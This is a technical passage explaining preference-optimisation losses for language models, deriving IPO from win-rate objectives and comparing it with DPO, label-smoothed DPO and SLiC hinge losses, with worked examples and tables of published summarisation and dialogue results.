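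Azar and colleagues also explain why RLHF with a separate reward model may be less prone to this problem. The rewards that best fit unanimous labels are also infinite, but developers regularise the reward model, which underfits it and keeps its reward gaps finite. Reinforcement learning then balances a finite gap against the KL penalty. If the fitted gap is 3 and $\beta = 1$, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of the better response over the worse one by $e^3$, or about 20. DPO does not train a separate reward model, so it lacks this regularisation.

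The explanation concerns training practice more than mathematics. An underfitted DPO policy is also the exact optimum for a finite reward, namely its own implicit reward, so it can stay just as close to the reference model. Azar and colleagues wanted a loss whose minimum stays near the reference model without relying on underfitting.

### A general objective for preferences

They begin with an objective that contains preference probabilities instead of rewards:

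$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x),\; y' \sim \mu(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\Psi\big(p(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\big] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The policy generates the response $y$, and the comparison response $y'$ is drawn from the sampling distribution $\mu$. Any non-decreasing function can serve as $\Psi$, which converts the probability that $y$ is preferred to $y'$ into a score. The coefficient $\tau$ has the same role as $\beta$ in the KL-regularised objective.

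If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, choosing the log-odds, $\Psi(q) = \log \frac{q}{1-q}$, recovers DPO and RLHF, because a response's average log-odds of being preferred equal its reward up to a constant.

The log-odds grow without limit as $q$ approaches 1. Raising a win probability from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.41 to the score, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.31. Azar and colleagues consider such large increases near certainty undesirable. At $q = 1$ the score is infinite, so no finite KL penalty can offset it.

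IPO uses the identity function, $\Psi(q) = q$. The objective is then the policy's average win rate against $\mu$, less the KL penalty. Each response has a reward equal to its own win rate,

$$p(y \succ \mu) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mu}\big[p(y \succ y')\big]$$

(the prompt is omitted from here on). By the same argument as for any other reward, the optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{p(y \succ \mu)}{\tau}\right)$$

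Because win rates lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy cannot change the odds between two responses by more than a factor of $e^{1/\tau}$ relative to the reference model, however one-sided the preferences are.

### From win rates to recorded labels

A developer could estimate the win rates and use them as rewards in reinforcement learning. To avoid that, Azar and colleagues take the logarithm of the optimal policy's formula and subtract one response from the other, as in the derivation of DPO. Writing $\rho(y,y')$ for the score difference between any two responses, the optimal policy satisfies

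$$\rho(y,y') = \frac{p(y \succ \mu) - p(y' \succ \mu)}{\tau}$$

for every pair. A policy that satisfies all these equations minimises the average squared error

$$\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \mu}\left[\left(\rho(y,y') - \frac{p(y \succ \mu) - p(y' \succ \mu)}{\tau}\right)^2\right]$$

If $\mu$ and the reference model give positive probability to the same responses, $\pi^*$ is the only minimum. The error is a convex quadratic function of the policy's logits, and it is flat only in the direction that changes every logit by the same amount, which leaves the policy unchanged.

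The win rates are still unknown, because the dataset records only who won each comparison. Let $I(y,y')$ be 1 if $y$ won and 0 if it lost. The next step replaces the difference in win rates with this label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \mu}\left[\left(\rho(y,y') - \frac{I(y,y')}{\tau}\right)^2\right]$$

The substitution works only on average over pairs. For a single pair, the average label is $p(y \succ y')$, which generally differs from the difference between the two responses' win rates against $\mu$.

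To see why, expand both squares. The $\rho^2$ terms are the same, and the terms without $\rho$ do not depend on the policy, so only the products of $\rho$ with the label or the win rates matter. Write $a(y)$ for a response's log-ratio, so that $\rho(y,y') = a(y) - a(y')$, and $w(y)$ for its win rate. Averaging over opponents gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\rho\, I] = \mathbb{E}\big[a(y)\,w(y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[a(y')\,(1 - w(y'))\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(2w(y) - 1)\,a(y)\big]$$

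The average win rate over $\mu$ is one half, because every comparison has one winner. Using this fact, the product with the win rates gives the same result:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\rho\,(w(y) - w(y'))\big] = 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[a(y)\,w(y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[a(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(2w(y) - 1)\,a(y)\big]$$

The two squared errors therefore differ only by a constant. The proof requires $y$ and $y'$ to be independent draws from the same distribution. Pairs that combine a strong model's answer with a weak model's, like those in the Olmo 3 recipe, do not meet this condition.

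Each recorded comparison can enter the loss in either order. With the chosen response first, the label is 1 and the error is $(\rho - 1/\tau)^2$. With the rejected response first, the label is 0 and the score difference changes sign, so the error is $\rho^2$. The average of the two is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\left(\rho - \frac{1}{\tau}\right)^2 + \rho^2\right] = \left(\rho - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{4\tau^2}$$

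Dropping the constant leaves the IPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\left(\rho - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right]$$

The target $1/(2\tau)$ is thus halfway between the targets for the two orders, $1/\tau$ and 0.

### The running example under IPO

In the running example, $\rho = 5$. With $\tau = 0.1$, the IPO target is also 5, so the loss is zero and this pair no longer contributes to the gradient. At $\beta = 0.1$, DPO still has a loss of 0.474 on the pair and keeps increasing $\rho$.

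The derivative of the IPO loss with respect to $\rho$ is $2(\rho - 1/(2\tau))$. The table compares how strongly each loss raises $\rho$, as a multiple of its strength before the first update. Negative numbers mean the update lowers $\rho$.

| $\rho$ | DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | IPO, $\tau = 0.1$ | IPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 1.76 | 5 | 625 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 25 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.24 | −3 | 225 |
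| 50 | 0.01 | −9 | 2,025 |

IPO penalises a pair that overshoots the target as much as one that falls short by the same distance. If one answer is excellent and the other is nonsense, and training on other pairs has already raised $\rho$ to 20, IPO pushes the model to narrow the gap. The squared error also puts no limit on the influence of a single pair. With a target of 5, a mislabelled pair at $\rho = -20$ has five times the weight it had at the start of training, whereas DPO's weight can at most double.

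### Published forms of the loss

Papers and software write the IPO loss in several ways, so the same value of $\beta$ or $\tau$ can give different targets. The conference version of Azar and colleagues' paper multiplies the squared error by $\tau$. *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment* (Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues, 2024) puts the coefficient inside the square. Tang and colleagues' general framework also does this, but with a different constant. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses $\beta$ for the reciprocal of $\tau$, so a larger $\beta$ there means a weaker penalty.

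| Source | Loss for one pair | Target for $\rho$ | Setting for a target of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azar and colleagues | $\tau\,(\rho - 1/(2\tau))^2$ | $1/(2\tau)$ | $\tau = 0.1$ |
| Grinsztajn and colleagues | $(1/2 - \beta\rho)^2$ | $1/(2\beta)$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
| Tang and colleagues | $(\beta\rho - 1)^2$ | $1/\beta$ | $\beta = 0.2$ |
| Chen and colleagues | $(\rho - \beta/2)^2$ | $\beta/2$ | $\beta = 10$ |

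Once the parameters are converted, all four losses have their minimum at the same $\rho$ and differ only by a constant factor, which scales the gradient. For instance, $(\beta\rho - 1)^2 = \beta^2(\rho - 1/\beta)^2$, and its target $1/\beta$ equals $1/(2\tau)$ when $\beta = 2\tau$. For a target of 5, the slope at $\rho = 0$ is −10 for the plain squared error, −1 with the extra factor of $\tau$, −0.4 in Tang and colleagues' form and −0.1 in Grinsztajn and colleagues'.

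The factor of $\tau$ makes the initial slope −1 for every value of $\tau$, so a developer can change the target without changing the first gradients. AdamW largely cancels constant factors in the loss. They matter more when training uses plain gradient descent, clips large gradients or adds a second loss term.

Hugging Face's 2024 documentation describes its $\beta$ for IPO as the reciprocal of the gap between the chosen and rejected log-ratios. Taken literally, this makes the target $1/\beta$, twice what Azar and colleagues' formula gives for the same value. Anyone copying a setting from another project should check the code that computes the loss.

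### The bandit experiments

The evidence in the IPO paper comes from bandit problems, in which the policy makes one choice from a short list and there is no text. The simplest has two actions, and the first always wins. With uniform $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $\mu$, the first action's win rate is 3/4, because half of its opponents are copies of itself, with which it ties. The second action's win rate is 1/4. The optimal IPO policy picks the first action with probability

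$$\frac{e^{0.75/\tau}}{e^{0.75/\tau} + e^{0.25/\tau}} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)$$

The IPO policy picks the first action with probability 0.51 at $\tau = 10$, 0.62 at $\tau = 1$ and 0.993 at $\tau = 0.1$. The fully optimised DPO policy picks it with probability 1 at all three settings.

Azar and colleagues next trained policies on samples, using three actions and three recorded comparisons in which $a$ beat $b$, $b$ beat $c$ and $a$ beat $c$. They ran Adam for 18,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, with batches of nine comparisons, and repeated each run with ten random seeds. DPO converged to always choosing $a$ at every value of $\tau$, while IPO stayed close to the uniform reference policy when $\tau$ was large.

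IPO's target need not hold for each pair separately. If three responses are ranked $a$, $b$, $c$ from best to worst, the score gap between $a$ and $c$ is the sum of the other two gaps, so the three gaps cannot all equal $1/(2\tau)$. The least-squares solution gives each neighbouring pair two thirds of the target and the outer pair four thirds. With a uniform reference policy, the probabilities of $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23 at $\tau = 1$. At $\tau = 0.1$, the policy picks $a$ 96% of the time.

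A third dataset was meant to show that DPO excludes an action that never wins, whereas IPO only makes it less likely. As printed, the dataset contains two comparisons, one in which $a$ beat $b$ and one in which $b$ beat $a$. Neither involves the third action, $c$, so the gradient for its logit is zero under both losses, and both losses are at their minimum when $a$ and $b$ are equally likely. These data cannot produce the reported result, but adding a comparison in which $a$ beat $c$ would, which suggests a misprint. The general claim still follows from the mathematics, and it often applies in practice, because in a dataset with one pair per prompt every rejected response has lost its only comparison.

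The last experiment uses four actions whose preferences do not fit a Bradley-Terry model. Each entry in the table is the probability that the row's action beats the column's.

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ | $y_4$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| $y_2$ | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| $y_3$ | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| $y_4$ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

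The first three actions form a cycle, and $y_4$ beats each of them 75% of the time. Azar and colleagues report that at $\tau = 0.1$, IPO favoured $y_4$ and DPO favoured $y_1$. They attribute DPO's result to the 0.99 in the first row, which becomes very large on the log-odds scale.

The minimum of the DPO loss does not support this. As shown earlier, rewards fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss rank responses by their average win rate against $\mu$. Under uniform sampling, $y_4$ has the highest average, so with a uniform reference policy DPO's optimum also gives it the highest probability. The average log-odds are also higher for $y_4$, at 0.82 to 0.60. Azar and colleagues do not specify how they sampled the comparisons, so the reported choice of $y_1$ may come from the sample or from incomplete training.

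The same argument applies beyond this table. IPO's reward is the average win rate, which also determines the order of DPO's fitted rewards. If both losses use independent draws from the same $\mu$ and both have a finite minimum, they put the responses' log-ratios in the same order. IPO does not assume Bradley-Terry preferences, but at the optimum this changes only the size of the gaps between them.

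Azar and colleagues use examples to prove that IPO's optimum stays near the reference policy when the labels are unanimous. They conclude that these examples are enough to prove IPO better suited than DPO to sampled preferences. However, the examples don't show whether staying near the reference policy helps a language model with billions of parameters that trains for one pass over its data, and the paper left such tests to future work.

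### Early stopping and label smoothing

Stopping training early also limits DPO, as Azar and colleagues acknowledge. The gradient weight shrinks as $\rho$ grows, so each further increase takes longer. In the small three-response model from the section on computing the loss, plain gradient descent needs about 25 steps to raise $\rho$ to 22, about 210 to reach 44 and about 1,850 to reach 66. Adam weakens this slowdown because it rescales small gradients. In the bandit experiments, each of the 18,000 steps could move a logit by roughly 0.01, which was more than enough for DPO to reach its extreme solution. Language-model training usually makes far fewer passes over each pair.

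The theory of training that stops before convergence is less developed. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li analyse training over a finite number of steps for a family of losses that includes DPO, IPO and SLiC. They describe how generalisation declines under different kinds of noise as the share of noisy labels grows.

Label smoothing goes further and gives DPO a finite minimum. Hugging Face's trainer offers it under the name conservative DPO. The developer sets a probability $\varepsilon$, between 0 and 0.5, that a recorded label is wrong, and the loss for a pair becomes

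$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log \sigma(\beta\rho) - \varepsilon \log \sigma(-\beta\rho)$$

This is the average DPO loss on a pair for which a share $1-\varepsilon$ of judges prefers the chosen response, so, as before, the minimum is where $\sigma(\beta\rho) = 1 - \varepsilon$. The target is therefore

$$\rho = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the target is 22. Matching IPO's target of 5 at the same $\beta$ requires $\varepsilon = 0.38$, which is implausible as an error rate but can legitimately be used to set the target.

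Conservative DPO and IPO can thus share a target but treat distant pairs differently. The slope of the smoothed loss is $\beta(\sigma(\beta\rho) - 1 + \varepsilon)$, which approaches $-\beta(1-\varepsilon)$ far below the target and $\beta\varepsilon$ far above. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the maximum downward push on $\rho$ is therefore a ninth of the maximum upward push. IPO's slope grows in proportion to the distance from the target on both sides.

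Hugging Face's trainer also has a setting called robust DPO, which subtracts a multiple of the loss for the reversed label instead of adding it. It uses the same $\varepsilon$ to make the result an unbiased estimate of the loss on clean labels. The robust loss has no finite target, because on a pair with one recorded label it falls without limit as $\rho$ grows.

Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, argue that IPO does not fully repair the KL penalty either. Its loss controls only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities. In the running example, lowering the log-probabilities from −42 and −50 to −142 and −150 would leave $\rho$ at 5 and the loss at zero, although both responses would have become practically impossible. Their lost probability could go to any response outside the dataset.

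The objection is correct for ordinary preference data, because two responses per prompt provide far less coverage than a unique optimum requires. Jiang and colleagues propose adding a supervised loss on the reference model's training data, which directly favours policies that keep those responses probable. IPO sets a finite target for the score difference on the recorded pairs, but controlling the rest of the distribution requires such a loss or fresh samples from the policy.

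### Summed or averaged log-probabilities

The IPO paper does not discuss whether $\rho$ should use each response's total log-probability or its average per token, as Grinsztajn and colleagues, who include Azar, point out. The question did not arise in the paper's bandit experiments, which involve no tokens. Its derivation treats a response as a single choice, which implies the total. Hugging Face's 2024 documentation specifies the average for IPO and the sum for DPO, and attributes the averaging to the IPO paper. In a 2026 copy of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the entry for a related trainer still specifies length-normalised log-probabilities for IPO.

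The choice between summing and averaging over tokens has a large effect because the target is a fixed number. In the running example, with 30 tokens in the chosen response and 20 in the rejected one, the averaged score difference $\bar\rho$ is only 0.2. At $\tau = 0.1$, the target is 5. The summed difference already meets it, so the summed loss is zero, but the averaged difference is still far below it, and the averaged loss is $(0.2 - 5)^2 \approx 23$.

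Reaching $\bar\rho = 5$ would also distort the policy. Under the reference model, the chosen response has a log-probability of −45, or −1.5 per token. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the chosen response can contribute at most 1.5 to $\bar\rho$. The remaining 3.5 must come from the rejected response, whose log-probability would have to fall from −48 to −118 or lower. To keep the policy where it is in the example, the averaged version needs a target of 0.2, which means $\tau = 2.5$.

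Grinsztajn and colleagues compared both versions of IPO and DPO by training Llama 2 7B on the Reddit summaries for two epochs. A reward model ranked the training pairs and scored the results, so the scores measure agreement with that model rather than with people. The best $\beta$ for IPO was 0.01 with sums and 0.3 with averages. These values set targets of 50 for the whole response and 1.67 per token, which are equivalent for a 30-token response. The best $\beta$ for DPO also differed by a factor of 30, from 0.1 with sums to 3 with averages. Most of the difference in the best $\beta$ between sums and averages could therefore be a change of units.

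With averaging, the reward also rose more slowly at first than with sums, then reached higher values before settling at a similar level. Over the first one and a half epochs, averaging gave higher rewards for summaries of the same length. Later, all four methods began to exploit the reward model, and the averaged ones did so more. Some of their summaries ended in endless punctuation. One summarisation task is not enough to settle which version is better, but it shows that a comparison of IPO with DPO is hard to interpret without knowing how the code treats length.

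Grinsztajn and colleagues also give averaging a derivation of its own. They first replace the reference model with a version based on the geometric mean of each response's token probabilities, apply the KL-regularised objective to that, and then reverse the transformation. The resulting policy satisfies

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

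The reward now determines the log-ratio per token. Two responses with equal rewards but different lengths can have very different total log-ratios, because the total is the per-token log-ratio multiplied by the number of tokens.

### How sampling shapes the optimum

IPO's reward is a win rate against $\mu$, so its optimal policy depends on which responses the developer sampled, whereas DPO's does not if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. In the earlier three-response example, with rewards of 0, $\log 9$ and $\log 2$ for A, B and C, DPO's score difference between B and C is 15.0 at $\beta = 0.1$ for any $\mu$ that includes all three. IPO's difference at $\tau = 0.1$ is 2.9 if $\mu$ is uniform, 2.5 if 80% of the samples are A, and 3.1 if 80% are B (with the rest split equally).

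Chen and colleagues study this dependence in general. They ask whether IPO with a uniform reference policy gives the highest probability to a Condorcet winner, a response that a majority prefers to each of the others. They prove that no fixed sampling distribution guarantees this for all preferences. Suppose that 55% of judges prefer A to B, 55% prefer A to C, and 95% prefer B to C. Under uniform sampling, B has a win rate of 0.63 and A only 0.53, because of B's large margin over C. IPO therefore ranks B first, although A is the Condorcet winner.

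A sampling distribution suited to the particular preferences can correct this. If 90% of the samples are A and the rest are split equally, the win rates are 0.505 for A and 0.478 for B. Chen and colleagues prove that some such distribution exists whenever there is a Condorcet winner, and that it can be a reasonable one that favours better responses. However, the developer has to estimate the preferences before choosing the distribution. Chen and colleagues also construct consistent orderings that IPO cannot reproduce in full under any sampling distribution that covers every response.

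IPO avoids these reversals and reproduces the order under every sampling distribution if the judges' majorities never shrink as two responses move further apart in the order. Bradley-Terry preferences have this property, but the example with A, B and C does not, because B beats C by a larger majority than A does.

Sampling affects diversity even when the order of responses is preserved. Chen and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, drawing more samples from the better responses widens the gaps between them in the trained policy. These conditions hold, for example, when there are a few good responses, moderately separated in quality, and a long tail of poor ones. A developer who samples from an already well-trained model may therefore get a more concentrated policy than the same $\tau$ would give with broader data.

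The dependence on $\mu$ becomes a feedback loop when the policy itself supplies the samples. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, analyse a version of IPO that draws both responses from the current policy and has a trained preference model label them. Training is at rest when

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{p(y \succ \pi)}{\tau}\right)$$

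The policy is now both the player and its own opponent. Calandriello and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is the Nash equilibrium of a two-player game in which each player tries to win comparisons while staying close to the reference model. At this equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing its policy. The result no longer depends on an outside model's responses, which were the main arbitrary element in offline IPO.

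Repeated rounds of training do not always reach the equilibrium. Suppose B always beats A, C always beats B and A always beats C, with a uniform reference policy and $\tau = 0.1$. The equilibrium gives each response a probability of one third. If the first round's samples are all A, IPO's optimum puts 99% of the probability on B. The next round moves nearly all of it to C, and the policy keeps cycling through the three responses.

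Chen and colleagues prove that such oscillations can persist when each round changes the policy a great deal and most samples come from the latest policy. When preferences are strongly ordered, the same settings can instead make the policy collapse onto a few responses. They also analyse reference models that the developer updates between rounds, and they find similar behaviour for DPO. The remedies are a stronger penalty, a slower-moving reference model and some samples from outside the current policy. Calandriello and colleagues' second algorithm, IPO-MD, uses the last of these, sampling from a mixture of the current policy and the reference model.

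## SLiC: a margin loss, with and without a reference model

Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) trains with a hinge loss, which decreases linearly until the chosen response leads the rejected one by a set margin, then stays at zero. Two losses are called SLiC. The original SLiC-HF loss of May 2023 computes the lead from the policy's log-probabilities, without a reference model. The later loss uses the score difference $\rho$ instead, like DPO.

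### Two losses under one name

Zhao and colleagues minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SLiC-HF}} = \max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log \pi(y_{\text{target}} \mid x)$$

The first term is the hinge, with margin $\delta$. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, is the ordinary supervised cross-entropy loss on a target response. The target is either an example response from the fine-tuning data or the best of several responses sampled from the model. A SLiC paper from 2022 ranked the model's outputs by their similarity to a reference text. The "HF" in SLiC-HF stands for human feedback, which replaced that similarity ranking.

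In September 2023, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, put the score difference inside the hinge:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge-norm}} = \max(0,\; 1 - \beta\rho)$$

"Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization" presents a variant of the SLiC loss as the support vector machine counterpart of DPO's logistic regression. The variant is called "hinge-norm" because it normalises the policy's probabilities by the reference model's, and it omits the cross-entropy term.

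The two hinges are closely related. Write $\Delta$ for the chosen response's log-probability minus the rejected one's under the policy, and $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the same gap under the reference model. Then $\rho = \Delta - \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and

$$\max(0,\; 1 - \beta\rho) = \beta \max\!\left(0,\; \tfrac{1}{\beta} + \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}} - \Delta\right)$$

The normalised hinge is therefore a plain hinge whose margin varies from pair to pair. The table shows the gap $\Delta$ at which each loss reaches zero, with $\delta = 1$ (Zhao and colleagues' setting) and $\beta = 0.1$.

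| Pair | Gap at the start | Plain hinge is zero from | Normalised hinge is zero from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 3 | 1 | 13 |
| Responses equally likely | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Rejected response far more likely | −20 | 1 | −10 |

The plain hinge loss is zero on the running example from the start, because the reference model already favours the chosen response by more than the margin. On the last pair, it reaches zero only after the gap has risen by 21. The normalised hinge loss reaches zero on every pair once the gap has risen by 10, and on the last pair the policy still strongly favours the rejected response at that point.

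Later authors often call the normalised hinge loss SLiC, the name of the original loss. Calandriello and colleagues do so after explaining that the normalised hinge refines the original. *Cal-DPO* (2024) and *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) also use the name SLiC for it, as do Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) in *BPO*, who cite the SLiC-HF paper for the loss. Roitman (2026), in the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, calls it SLiC-HF and runs it with the "hinge" option in Hugging Face's TRL library. Yao, Yuan and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints*, call it DPO-Hinge instead.

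Other works, including *3D-Properties* (2024) and the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), keep the original form. A published "SLiC" result can therefore come from either loss. The quickest way to tell which is to check whether $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ appears in the formula or the code.

### How the hinge acts during training

In the running example, $\rho = 5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, so the normalised hinge loss is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. Its derivative with respect to $\rho$ is constant at $-\beta$ while $\rho$ is below $1/\beta = 10$, and zero above that. Before the first update $\rho = 0$, so the loss is 1 for every pair, whatever the value of $\beta$.

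The three-response model from the section on computing the loss shows the difference from DPO. With a learning rate of 10, the hinge loss gives the same first step as DPO did with a learning rate of 20. Each hinge step adds 2 to $\rho$, so $\rho$ reaches 10 after five steps and the updates stop. Five DPO steps bring $\rho$ only to 8.2, but later steps keep raising it by ever smaller amounts.

Unlike IPO, the hinge never lowers $\rho$. If training on other pairs has raised a pair's $\rho$ to 50, its loss is still zero. The hinge also never increases the weight of a mislabelled pair, whereas DPO and IPO can. If the labels for a pair conflict, the loss is lowest when $\rho$ is at the margin, however small the majority.

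Below the margin, the hinge makes the unweighted update that Rafailov and colleagues blamed for degenerate text. The update stops once the margin is passed, which protects the model only if the margin is reachable. Yao and colleagues had this problem when they trained a model of 0.5 billion parameters with a related loss that applies a separate hinge to each response. Few responses ever passed the margin at $\beta = 0.1$, while at $\beta = 1$ or more, so many passed it within a few iterations that training stalled. Their printed formula multiplies the log-ratio by $\beta$ twice, which at $\beta = 0.1$ puts the threshold at a log-ratio of 100 instead of 10. If their code did the same, that would explain why so few responses passed the margin at that setting.

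### Cross-entropy or a reference model

The cross-entropy term and the reference model both keep the policy from drifting, but they control different things. The cross-entropy term acts on the absolute probability of its target. *3D-Properties* derives the gradients of the SLiC loss with the chosen response as that target. When the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities is below the margin, the loss pushes the chosen log-probability up with weight $1 + \lambda$ and the rejected one down with weight 1. Above the margin, the chosen response keeps the weight $\lambda$ and the rejected one has none.

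If both log-probabilities fell by 100, this loss would rise by $100\lambda$, while the normalised hinge, like the IPO loss, would not change.

With a target from the fine-tuning data, the term works more like an anchor. The starting model already nearly minimises the cross-entropy on those data, so the term has little effect at first and has more effect as the hinge loss moves the policy away. Zhao and colleagues compare it to the KL penalty in RLHF, and add that a KL penalty performed about as well in the earlier SLiC work.

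A reference model supplies the starting gap for each pair, which the cross-entropy term cannot. Subtracting $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ largely removes the effect of length and rare words on the log-probabilities. The plain hinge has no such correction, so if people chose a long summary over a short one, the loss reaches zero only when the policy gives the long one the higher total probability. Tang and colleagues' theorem also uses the reference model to connect the loss to the KL-regularised objective.

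SLiC-HF keeps only the policy's weights in memory during training. Zhao and colleagues estimate that this takes a quarter of the memory PPO needs for its four networks. Compared with DPO or the normalised hinge, it saves at most half. For a model of 11 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, the reference copy takes 22 gigabytes. A developer can also avoid keeping that copy in memory by computing the reference log-probabilities before training. The cross-entropy term adds computation when its target is not the chosen response, because each step must then process a third sequence.

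It is unclear how much the cross-entropy term contributes. Liu and colleagues trained with a plain hinge loss on Reddit summaries with $\lambda$ at 0, 0.5, 5, 50 and 500, and the win rate stayed between 67.3% and 67.8%, so they dropped the term. The result at 500 is odd because a weight that large should dominate the hinge loss and keep the model close to its starting point, where summaries were much worse. The implementation may have scaled the term differently from the formula.

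### SLiC-HF on Reddit summaries

Zhao and colleagues tested two ways of getting training pairs for a 770-million-parameter T5 model. The direct version trains on the human comparisons, whose summaries came from other models. The sample-and-rank version draws eight summaries per post from the fine-tuned model. An 11-billion-parameter ranking model, trained on the human comparisons, then picks winners in a knockout tournament, and each match gives one training pair.

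The same ranking model also served as the judge, comparing each system's summaries with the ones people had written.

| Training | Win rate | Average words |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 45.0% | 23.6 |
| Further fine-tuning on the human-chosen summaries | 51.7% | 31.2 |
| Further fine-tuning on the best of eight samples | 65.4% | 28.3 |
| SLiC-HF, direct | 82.9% | 41.0 |
| SLiC-HF, samples ranked by a reward model | 82.4% | 38.4 |
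| SLiC-HF, samples ranked by the ranking model | 86.2% | 38.0 |

Imitating good summaries helped much less than contrasting them with bad ones. The advantage of sampling (86.2%) over direct training (82.9%) is less certain, because the ranking model that judged the summaries had also labelled the sampled training data. When a separate reward model supplied the labels, sampling did no better than direct training. Zhao and colleagues attribute this difference to the ranking model's accuracy, since it agreed with people on 73.2% of held-out pairs, about two points more than the reward model. The higher score could reflect both this accuracy and the use of the same model as labeller and judge.

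During direct training, the loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer without levelling off. The 82.9% comes from a checkpoint that the researchers selected with the ranking model, from before the summaries had grown too long. They suspect the length grew because the other models' summaries were too unlike the policy's own. The plain hinge may also have contributed. If people tended to choose the longer summary, those pairs would start furthest below the margin, and the loss would push on them for longest.

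Using a larger policy helped more than drawing more samples. The win rate reached 96.1% with 11 billion parameters, while drawing 64 candidates instead of eight raised the small model's rate only to 86.4%.

Human raters confirmed the main result. On 100 posts, they picked the SLiC-HF summary as the best of four 73% of the time. The other three were the human-written summary, one from the fine-tuned model, and one from a model fine-tuned further on the best samples.

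Raters also compared the 770-million-parameter model with the published outputs of a 6-billion-parameter PPO model. They preferred SLiC-HF by 66% to 34% when the ranking model had supplied the labels, and by 56% to 44% when the reward model had, though the second difference was not statistically significant. SLiC-HF's summaries were longer, at 36.9 words against 33.0 in the first comparison, and Zhao and colleagues report that the results were similar once they controlled for length. So the experiment shows that a much smaller model could match this PPO model without reinforcement learning, but it is weaker evidence that SLiC-HF wrote better summaries.

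### The same pairs with different losses

Liu and colleagues compared the plain hinge, the normalised hinge and DPO's log-sigmoid on the same pairs, again with a 770-million-parameter T5 model. The pairs came from the Reddit summaries and the helpfulness part of the Anthropic dialogues. They set $\beta$ to 0.05 in all three losses, which gives both hinges a margin of 20. Their plain hinge therefore has a different margin from SLiC-HF and also lacks its cross-entropy term.

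They also varied where the pairs came from. Besides the human comparisons, they used responses sampled from the fine-tuned model and labelled by an 11-billion-parameter ranking model. Their own method, statistical rejection sampling optimisation (RSO), aims to draw responses from the optimal policy of the KL-regularised objective. It samples 64 candidates from the fine-tuned model and accepts each with probability $\exp((r - r_{\max})/\beta)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward among the candidates still available. This $\beta$ is a separate setting, which they fixed at 0.5, so a candidate whose reward is 1 below the maximum has a 14% chance of being accepted. RSO stops after accepting eight candidates, and the ranking model labels pairs of them.

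The table gives the share of comparisons each model won against the dataset's target text. The judge was PaLM 2-L, a large Google language model prompted with a few worked examples.

| Task and source of pairs | Plain hinge | Normalised hinge | Log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, human comparisons | 60.5% | 66.6% | 67.7% |
| Reddit, fine-tuned model's samples | 67.3% | 68.5% | 69.0% |
| Reddit, RSO samples | 69.3% | 70.8% | 71.9% |
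| Dialogues, human comparisons | 15.7% | 22.9% | 24.0% |
| Dialogues, fine-tuned model's samples | 30.7% | 36.0% | 39.6% |
| Dialogues, RSO samples | 32.6% | 38.6% | 41.0% |

The log-sigmoid loss scores higher than the normalised hinge loss in every row, by at most 1.1 points on Reddit and 3.6 on the dialogues. With either loss, replacing the human comparisons with RSO samples added about 4 points on Reddit and 16 to 17 on the dialogues. This also replaced the human labels with a model's, so the gain may not come from the responses alone.

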